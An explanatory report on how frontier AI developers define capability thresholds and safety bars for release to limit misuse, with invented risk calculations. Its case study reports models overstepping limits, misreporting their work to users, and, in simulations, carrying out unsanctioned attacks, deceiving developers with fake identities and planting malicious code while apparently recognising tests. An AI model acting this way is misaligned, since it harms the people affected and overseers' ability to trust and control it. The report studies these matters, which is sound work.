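# Safety bars for releasing frontier AI models: how developers set and justify them to prevent misuse

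## How frontier models are released and how they can be misused

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A model that helps a chemist plan an experiment may also be able to help somebody make a poison. Deliberately using a model to cause harm is called misuse, as distinct from the model acting wrongly on its own. The companies say they check for this risk before a release, and they have published rules for the check. Broadly, the rules set out levels of dangerous ability and the protection a company must have in place before it releases a model at each level. Together, these levels and protections make up a safety bar.

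How high the bar ought to be depends partly on the kind of release, because a developer can undo some releases and not others.

### Forms of release

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with this file and enough computing power can run the model. The two important features of a release are therefore who holds the weights and who may send requests to the model.

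The narrowest form of release is internal use, where only the company's own staff and systems work with the model. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and placed protection against misuse at scale under external deployment. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco's November 30 report on an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Such a pause does not by itself rule out internal use or use by a few chosen partners.

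Release to those partners is the next, wider stage. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the example of a small number of trusted testers. The company may skip its full assessment of dangerous capabilities before releasing a model to such testers if its governance body accepts the remaining risk. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* divides release more finely, into internal, limited, controlled, closed and open. In a controlled release, a fixed percentage of a product's users get the model before everyone else, for instance to compare two versions.

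Developers usually release a model to the public as an app or a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents. A developer can also release one model in two forms at once. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners could use. Fable 5 had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic did the same with the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

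The last form is the open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta says one benefit of open release is that outsiders can inspect a model's abilities.

In every form of release except open weights, requests pass through a system that the developer runs, so the developer can watch for abuse, close an account, tighten a safeguard overnight or switch the model off. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on June 12, 2026, after a US government export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind. A company that found its model helping with an attack could cut off access in the same way. It could not do this with an open-weight model, because copies are on other people's machines. The developer also cannot see what people ask those copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Meta accordingly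 gives a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that would make it update its published risk report.

Even a hosted release is only partly reversible, because turning the model off does not delete answers that people have already saved.

### Uplift and dual use

The important measure of misuse risk is uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of causing harm compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model can, for example, discuss anthrax fluently without making anyone more able to cause harm with it.

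Suppose someone with a biology degree wants to grow a known pathogen, but the cultures keep dying. A model provides almost no uplift if it repeats a protocol that a search engine would have found. It provides much more if it works out what went wrong from the person's description and the next attempt succeeds, because this person could not have asked an experienced colleague for that help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a similar distinction. It places general information that takes an expert to interpret in the lowest risk tier. The next tier up covers help that resembles a conversation with a specialist and that a layperson would struggle to find in manuals or online.

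Uplift therefore depends on both the model and the person using it. The same answer may make a novice much more likely to succeed but give a professional no new information, so Meta distinguishes between high-skill and low-skill attackers when it works out how a catastrophe might happen.

The second idea is dual use, meaning that something is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. An engineer who maintains a widely used program may ask a model to find a flaw to repair, and a thief may ask for the same search, perhaps in identical words, in order to break in. Writing about its Astra model in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that more capable models can strengthen defences and also enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". Similarly, knowledge of how a virus spreads is useful to both vaccine makers and attackers. A developer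 could in principle train a model to know less about such subjects, but that would also make it less useful to engineers and vaccine makers.

### Why weapons and cyberattacks rather than spam

People misuse AI models every day for spam, petty fraud and cheating. Developers have rules against these things, but they seldom build a safety bar around them. The clearest account of why is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it most closely:

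- plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the model to severe harm;
- measurable: the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage;
- net new: nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021;
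- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can repair it.

Spam fails several of these criteria. People sent it in bulk long before language models existed, it doesn't kill anyone, and better filters can stop the next batch. An engineered epidemic or an automated campaign against many well-defended computer systems meets the criteria far more easily. OpenAI accordingly tracks two areas of misuse, biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Its third tracked category, AI that speeds up AI research, mainly concerns human control of AI systems. Within the first area, OpenAI prioritizes testing for biological threats because they could do more damage than chemical ones.

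Fraud is a less clear-cut case than spam. Its total cost may be very large, but it is spread across many separate losses, some of which a bank can refund. The criteria exclude such harm by design, which doesn't mean the harm is small. OpenAI says its other safety measures address many harms that don't meet the criteria. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise leaves non-catastrophic concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on social effects.

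Most developers' safety policies cover about the same kinds of misuse. The research organisation METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In its table, every company except Cohere names biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all name cyberattacks. Cohere concentrates on risks in particular fields of use and instead lists more ordinary harms: malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

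OpenAI places nuclear weapons in a second class of risks that need more research, although nobody doubts their severity. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* gives three reasons: the necessary expertise is classified, fissile material and special equipment are hard to get, and a company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

Persuasion is more contested. OpenAI's first framework had a category for it, whose top level was a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest. The company dropped the category in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this "entirely unpersuasive" and argued that society may well have to do part of the work of resisting manipulation, but the developer must still do its own part. The objection has some force because one of the five criteria,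 measurability, depends on the state of testing rather than on the size of the danger. A serious risk could therefore be left off the list because nobody yet knows how to test for it. Google still counts harmful manipulation among its misuse domains. OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but with an exploratory approach, and it argues there that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

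### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. The most familiar is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Another is a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests, outputs or the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces.

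Developers combine several safeguards because any one of them may fail. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) includes an October 2024 plan for doing this in four layers. The first layer is access controls. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards, and the company may adjust them for a partner after checking the partner's trustworthiness and the value of the work. The second layer is classifiers that read each request and the model's reply in real time. The classifier that reads the reply updates its score as the text appears, so the user notices little delay.

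The third layer is monitoring after the fact, so it can be slower and more thorough. A model that takes little compute to run might scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model for close analysis. The last layer is a procedure for responding to jailbreaks that have already worked. Once monitoring detects a jailbreak or an outside researcher reports one, staff fix the vulnerability and retrain the classifiers on the new pattern. Until a fix is ready, they can change the model's standing instructions and send unclear cases to human reviewers.

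All four layers depend on the developer running the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can simply leave the classifiers out.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what protection a model needs. According to Google, the core of a framework is to identify the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further protection, test whether a model has reached them, prepare countermeasures in advance and, where appropriate, involve outsiders. By METR's count, all twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, and nine state conditions under which they would halt a release.

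METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19 that year. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before a model reached the next capability level. OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such rules. Four more have joined since, and twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025.

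The frameworks began as voluntary documents, though laws in California and the European Union now require something similar. They also change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions in less than three years, and in its February 2026 announcement of version 3.0 it said that it had learned a great deal about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits. These are the latest known versions in early December 2026:

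| Developer | Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (formerly Frontier AI Framework) | 2 | undated |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | April 15, 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | unnumbered | May 28, 2026 |

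OpenAI appears twice because its two documents serve different purposes. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets its legal duties, and there it sets a much lower threshold for severe risk, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. When announcing this newer document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for its handling of the most serious risks.

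OpenAI is revising that framework, as Constantin (2026) reported on August 18 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The same day, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI pointed to two recent warnings: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and early evidence that its model Astra might have reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. For that judgement, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 framework.

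## What a safety bar requires

Most developers' frameworks contain the same rule for release, though they use different terms. A developer may release a model if its dangerous abilities are below the capability threshold, or if they are above it and the developer has put adequate safeguards in place. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes capability thresholds this way and compares them with the limits that regulators set for aircraft, nuclear plants and ships.

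The developer first measures what the model can do without extra safeguards. A model that falls short of the threshold needs only the company's ordinary protections. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and decide whether that risk is acceptable.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes two thresholds. A model reaches an enabling capability threshold when it has an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released it without further safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold is the test of whether a model with that ability can be released once the safeguards are working. A developer may therefore release a model that has passed a capability threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6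 Astra in September 2026 even though it had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and OpenAI kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

The decision at the second step also depends on society's resilience, which the Forum lists as a factor alongside the model's abilities and the expected strength of the safeguards. The same model with the same safeguards could therefore fail one year and pass the next if hospitals and power companies had repaired their software in between.

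### Residual risk as a sum

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. For misuse, one can write the residual risk R as a sum over threat scenarios:

R = Σ (Nᵢ × pᵢ × Hᵢ)

Here i is one scenario, such as a person with little training using the model to grow and release a pathogen. N is the number of attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds when the attacker has the safeguarded model, and H is the harm if it succeeds.

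The developer of an invented model, Heron 2, considers only two scenarios. In the first, 50 people a year attempt a biological attack, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 20,000 people. This contributes 10 expected deaths a year. In the second, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to disable a hospital's computers, 1 in 1,000 succeeds, and each success kills 10 people. This also contributes 10, so R is 20 expected deaths a year.

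Safeguards mostly reduce p. Account checks may also reduce N by deterring some people, but H depends largely on things an AI company doesn't control, such as vaccines and backups. R also includes attacks that would have succeeded without the model, so the marginal risk is R minus the harm that the same people would have done with other tools. Koessler and colleagues advise stating this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

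Developers rarely fill in these numbers, and each term is hard to estimate. Governments hold the intelligence on how many people want to carry out such attacks and how capable they are, while companies know what their models can do and how people use them. Few incidents exist from which to estimate p, and attackers, unlike worn-out machine parts, adapt to safeguards. H may depend mostly on very rare, very large disasters. The list of scenarios may also omit the one that matters. The Frontier Model Forum says that risk estimates for frontier AI are therefore more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, and that any numbers often come from experts rather than historical data.

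Using numerical risk estimates to decide whether a product can launch would also give the company a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate the added risk at each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the agent. For now, they recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on those thresholds to decide on release. They also found in 2024 that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, and much less how likely this was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example when few people who want to do harm can get access to the model.

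Even without numbers, the formula is useful for identifying which variables a claim is about. "Our classifiers stop most jailbreaks" is about p, and "hardly any terrorists have a laboratory" is about N and perhaps p. Neither claim alone establishes that R is small.

### Five meanings of "safe enough"

Even a perfect estimate of R would not decide a release, since somebody still has to choose what to compare it with. In its survey of members' frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum quoted OpenAI's test as whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon's as whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Both adverbs leave the comparison open. There are at least five candidates, and they give different verdicts on Heron 2:

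| Meaning of "safe enough" | Invented fact | Verdict on Heron 2, at 20 expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Below a fixed level of risk | The limit is 25 | Release |
| No worse than the previous model | Heron 1 stands at 12 | Withhold |
| No worse than what others offer | A rival's model stands at 30 | Release |
| Benefits exceed harms | Medical research with Heron 2 saves 400 lives a year | Release |
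| As low as practicable | A cheap extra classifier would cut the risk to 15 | Withhold until the developer adds it |

If the developer adds the classifier, Heron 2 passes the last test but is still worse than Heron 1.

Older industries usually set a fixed limit on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Setting the limit before estimating a particular product's risk makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk was found is acceptable.

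However, there is little agreement on the right level. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Heron 2 passes the limit in the table but would fail all of these, because its biological scenario has about a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of killing 20,000 people. An average doesn't show how bad the worst case is. To account for this, the Dutch nuclear industry requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely.

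Comparing a new model with the previous one is much easier, because the developer can run the same tests on both and doesn't need to estimate total deaths. But this approach allows as much risk as the company accepted last time, even if accepting it was a mistake. A more capable model will also tend to fail the comparison unless its safeguards have improved as fast as its abilities.

Comparison with what others offer rests on the argument from marginal risk, and here the standard can slip as other companies release riskier models.

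Weighing benefits against harms requires measuring both on one scale. Maritime regulators did this by borrowing a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, with benefits estimated from company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that this would work badly for AI, since revenue may not reflect the value of a fundamental scientific advance. The people who benefit may also be different from the people who are harmed. A count of lives saved and lost ignores this, but some ways of judging risk, based on fairness or rights, take it into account.

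The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" comes from Britain's 1974 workplace safety law. A company meets this standard when the cost of reducing the risk further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics call the principle vague and say it can hold back innovation. It also sets no maximum level of risk, so a very dangerous model would pass if nobody knew an affordable way to make it safer. Many industries therefore combine it with a fixed limit. An activity whose risk is above the limit is prohibited regardless of cost, and below the limit the company must keep reducing the risk while this is practicable. This combination seems better suited to frontier models than either part alone, although somebody still has to choose the limit.

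### What makes a bar high

The most obvious way to raise a bar is to accept less residual risk. A developer that is unsure of its risk estimates can also leave a margin for error by setting the limit lower than it otherwise would. Koessler and colleagues think this margin should be larger for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. With a margin, the developer will sometimes hold back a model that was safe enough to release.

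A strict bar may still cover very little. If the developer of Heron 2 had left out the hospital scenario, R would have been 10 instead of 20. The model would then have looked safer than Heron 1 if Heron 1's figure still counted both scenarios. Limits for single hazards therefore need to be lower than limits for all hazards together. US regulators of rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced the separate limits with one of 100 in a million for all three hazards combined, which is about the same in total. The period an assessment covers also matters, because one that looks 12 months ahead would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

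The burden of proof may matter most when the evidence is poor. Suppose Heron 2's developer knows only that the chance of a successful biological attack is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per attempt. R is then between 11 and 110, so it could be above or below the limit of 25. The developer cannot release Heron 2 if it must show that the model is safe, but the release goes ahead if an objector must show that the model is dangerous.

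*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) notes that food and drug makers are not the sole judges of their products' safety, and argues that AI companies should not be either. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain said that it also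 fell short in how it told users about the work it had done.

Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), in the Wall Street Journal, gives more detail. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest about what it had or hadn't done and at staying within its permissions. It would continue a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

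These cases aren't misuse. The user may have made a legitimate request, so a classifier for malicious requests would have nothing to detect. The two-step rule for misuse doesn't explain the decision either, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which was past the highest cyber threshold.

The safety bar also covers harm from a model's own unauthorised actions. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that a model with advanced cyber abilities could cause such harm even if nobody was trying to misuse it, and that such models therefore had to meet a very high standard of alignment, meaning that they act as people intend. The formula can include this danger if N is the number of ordinary tasks, p is the chance that the model oversteps harmfully on one of them, and H is the resulting harm. N is then enormous, so even a very small p may be too large.

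It is less clear which meaning of "safe enough" OpenAI applied. Jain's comparison with GPT-6 Astra suggests a rule that a new model must be no worse than the last one. But Jain also told Zeff that the model was not reliable enough to release safely, which sounds more like a fixed level. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, noted that the company had not publicly explained what its criteria meant. Also commenting there, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

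If the standard was the previous model, how strict that standard was depends largely on how safe the model was. OpenAI's safety overview described GPT-6 Astra as better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) pointed out that, on the day OpenAI shelved the successor, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

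The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned launch over a model's conduct, at some commercial cost. It is only weak evidence of how much misuse risk the company would accept, because the model failed for a reason other than misuse.

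## Choosing the capability level that triggers extra protection

Developers have to choose a capability threshold before they know what their next model will be able to do. A threshold that is too low restricts how biologists and programmers can use a model that poses little danger, while one that is too high lets attackers get help from a model before developers add the extra safeguards. Developers therefore use threat modelling, in which they start with a harm they want to prevent and work backwards to the model ability that would make it likely.

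### From a feared harm to a threshold

Meta gives the fullest account of the steps involved. It first lists catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, it describes threat scenarios, or ways somebody could bring it about, and then identifies the abilities a model would need to contribute. It designs tests only after these steps. Meta starts with outcomes because they change more slowly than models' abilities. Google similarly analyses the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, and defines each threshold as the minimal set of abilities a model would need for that harm.

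The developer first decides how severe a harm must be to count. OpenAI sets the level at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one of its five criteria for tracking a risk, which it took partly from Meta. OpenAI's list requires that a risk be measurable and Meta's doesn't, but in practice Meta also keeps some dangers, such as drone swarm attacks, out of its thresholds while the tests for them are immature.

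Developers also make assumptions about the attacker's skill, money and time. Anthropic's October 2024 policy was unusually specific about these. According to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company assumed attackers who had funding and up to a year to work, but no specialised expertise at the start.

The developer then looks for the obstacle that stops this person today. Meta thinks the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons is getting the materials rather than expert information. A model that explained weapon design perfectly would leave that obstacle in place, which is one reason Meta has no nuclear threshold yet.

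An invented biological attack with four steps shows how the obstacle determines the threshold. Suppose an untrained person has a 1 in 2 chance of obtaining a pathogen, a 1 in 50 chance of growing it, a 3 in 10 chance of preparing it for use and a 1 in 2 chance of releasing it effectively. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps worked, the chance of completing all four is their product:

1/2 × 1/50 × 3/10 × 1/2 = 0.0015, or 1.5 in 1,000

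The overall chance of success would only double if a model made the first step certain, but it would rise tenfold if a model raised the chance of growing the pathogen from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5. The developer should therefore set the threshold at the ability to get an untrained person through the growing step. If a later model made growing the pathogen almost certain to succeed, preparation would become the hardest step and would need its own threshold.

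To measure uplift, the developer also needs a baseline. OpenAI's is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, Google's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for its threshold on novel weapons, is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps small improvements from adding up unnoticed. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, ten small improvements could turn a novice into a capable attacker without any single model counting as significant help.

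### Thresholds for biology and chemistry

The main developers have made these four choices differently:

| Threshold | Attacker | Help from the model | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Severe: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost |
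| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody once the model controls laboratory equipment | Enables the expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle itself | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | "Catastrophic", with no figure |
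| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Replaces a world-leading specialist, from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google, Tracked Capability Level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Uplift in Google's reference scenarios | "Significant" but not severe, with no figure |
| Google, Critical Capability Level | The same | The same | "Severe", with no figure |
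| Meta, known medium-impact weapons | Small groups with low or moderate skill | A substantial contribution to complex laboratory work, or to making a weak attack worse | "Catastrophic", with no figure |
| Meta, known high-impact weapons | A well-resourced, highly skilled group | A substantial contribution to producing a dangerous agent at scale, or to strengthening a weaker one | The same |
| Meta, novel weapons | A highly skilled group with extensive resources | Meaningfully faster development of a new biological agent | The same |

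Thresholds for novices are mainly about how many people could carry out an attack, while those for experts are mainly about how bad the weapon could be. OpenAI describes its two levels in roughly this way. A High capability significantly increases an existing kind of threat, and a Critical one creates a new kind "with no ready precedent".

Small differences in wording can change which models reach a threshold. OpenAI's High threshold covers help with creating a weapon, whereas Anthropic's also requires help with deploying it. A model that could teach a novice to grow a pathogen but not to release it might therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google describes attackers by their resources and OpenAI describes them by their training, so an underfunded virologist fits Google's description but isn't the novice in OpenAI's High threshold.

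Google added its Tracked Capability Level in April 2026 to cover harms too small for its Critical Capability Level. Both levels assume the same attacker and the same kind of help, and differ only in the size of the harm. Google gives no number of deaths or dollars for either, so an outsider cannot tell where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. This matters because only a model at the Critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

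Recent experience suggests that developers need thresholds for skilled attackers as well as novices. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Trained scientists may already have the basic knowledge that novices lack, so a threshold based only on novices could miss the help that scientists would find most useful.

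### Thresholds for cybersecurity

Cyber thresholds depend less on who the attacker is, because the model may do most of the attacker's work. OpenAI's High level doesn't specify an attacker. A model reaches it by removing an existing bottleneck to larger cyber operations, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the search for useful security flaws and their exploitation. At this level, OpenAI is mostly concerned that many more attacks of the same kinds as today's could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

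The Critical level covers new kinds of attack, and a model can reach it in either of two ways. The first is to find flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and build working exploits for them, known as zero-day exploits, "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new attack strategy from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI says that a single person or group could then cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems.

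A model reaches Google's cyber threshold when it gives enough uplift with "high impact" attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Google doesn't specify who the attacker would be, and it has no lower Tracked Capability Level for cyberattacks.

Meta has three cyber outcomes, all defined by large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss". In the first, the model makes it much cheaper or faster to break into an organisation with typical defences. In the second, it finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. This is one of the few places where a developer measures a model's help in units an outsider could check. The third is fraud, extortion and scams on a very large scale, which other developers mostly leave to their ordinary rules. Meta doesn't say how much money would have to be lost.

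Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has no threshold for cyber operations. In May 2025, Anthropic had listed cyber operations as an ability that needed further study and said it would try to work out a threshold for a later version. One reason for waiting was that the same abilities might help defenders enough to make stricter safeguards unnecessary. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 to block high-risk cyber work, but outsiders can't tell from its published thresholds when such safeguards become necessary.

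### Why Anthropic changed its novel weapons threshold

Anthropic has described the attacker behind its higher weapons threshold in several ways. In version 2.2, from May 2025, the threshold concerned moderately resourced state programmes and included radiological and nuclear weapons. By April 2026, version 3.1 covered only chemical and biological weapons and used a team backed by experts as its example. Version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026, rewrote the threshold again, and version 3.4 kept the new text:

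| | Anthropic, version 3.1 | Anthropic, versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | For example, a "moderately resourced" team backed by experts | A "well-resourced" team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Help | Significantly helps the team make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Functionally substitutes for one of the world's few leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, from design to deployment |
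| Baseline | None stated in the threshold | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the policy's changelog. The new text makes that threat model fairly clear by naming a shortage of human expertise as the primary barrier to developing novel weapons. Under the old wording, a model might have counted because it saved a capable team a lot of time on literature searches and data analysis. That could be a significant help even if the team still had to recruit a specialist. The new threshold applies when the model removes that need.

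ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 presented the revision as a clarification rather than a change of substance. This is hard to reconcile with the two texts. The new threshold is harder to reach in one respect, because a model that made an expert team much faster but couldn't replace the missing specialist might have crossed the old threshold for help and would not cross the new one. It is easier to reach in another, because a model that could replace the specialist in building a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross it, whereas the old threshold required far greater damage.

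The revision probably improves the threshold, because it names the obstacle and the baseline, but it may not make the threshold stricter. Models seem more likely to speed up expert teams first than to replace the rarest experts first, and in that case the new wording would trigger extra protection later than the old wording would have.

### What happens when the threshold is a number

Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" sounds like the result of a calculation, so it is worth seeing what the calculation would involve. It resembles the earlier sum for residual risk, but E counts only the extra harm from the model, and the number of attempts is split in two:

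E = A × f × s × D

Here A is the number of people who want to carry out an attack and become capable of trying because of the model. Each of them makes f attempts a year, each attempt has a chance s of succeeding, and a successful attack kills D people.

Suppose the developer of Heron 2, the invented model discussed earlier, is preparing Heron 3. It decides that a model needs extra protection if, without it, the model would add more than 250 expected deaths a year. Its experts estimate that Heron 3 would make 200 more people capable of a biological attack and that each would make an attempt once in 20 years on average. That is 10 more attempts a year. If 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds and a successful attack kills 10,000 people, then

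E = 200 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100

Heron 3 is well below the threshold. But if 1 in 100 attempts succeeded, E would be 1,000, four times the threshold. If only 1 in 10,000 succeeded, E would be 10, and the developer might have little reason for concern. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in any of the others would have the same effect. If two inputs were each ten times too low, the true value of E would be 10,000.

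A tenfold error is quite possible, because these inputs are as hard to estimate as those for residual risk. Suppose 99 in 100 successful attacks killed 10,000 people, and the other started a pandemic that killed 10 million. The average would rise from 10,000 to about 110,000 deaths, and E would rise from 100 to about 1,100. The developer's decision would then depend almost entirely on an event that nobody has observed.

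The developer could try to avoid these problems by converting the limit into a capability threshold. If the other estimates are right, Heron 3 crosses the threshold when it raises the success rate to 1 in 400. But even if somebody found a safe way to run a trial, it would need several thousand participants to distinguish a success rate of 1 in 400 from 1 in 1,000. Converting the limit also wouldn't remove the uncertainty about A, f and D.

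The formula still helps identify which input a verbal threshold concerns. OpenAI's High threshold for biology mainly concerns A, because novices become capable of an attack. Its Critical threshold largely concerns D, because a novel pathogen could kill millions. In cybersecurity, automation mostly raises f, because one criminal can attack many more targets. If a developer's thresholds all concern the same input, it has probably missed a way a model could be dangerous.

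### Objections to the thresholds

Nearly every threshold relies on words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantially". A company that wants to release a model could always argue that the model's help to an attacker was real but not significant. Meta defines a substantial contribution as "a material factor" in an outcome, which leaves open what counts as material. Anthropic admits that one developer's view of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

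There are two replies to the criticism that thresholds are vague. First, clear thresholds can be wrong. Anthropic once had a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, but in 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, didn't justify stricter safeguards. Second, some vagueness is deliberate, because a full description of the steps in an attack and the obstacle at each one would help attackers. Meta withholds these details while it works out how to balance openness against security.

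Companies have said that models crossed vaguely worded thresholds, most clearly when OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. A stronger objection to vague wording is that a company can apply it honestly and still reach that conclusion one release too late. Nobody outside the company could show from the wording alone that it should have done so earlier.

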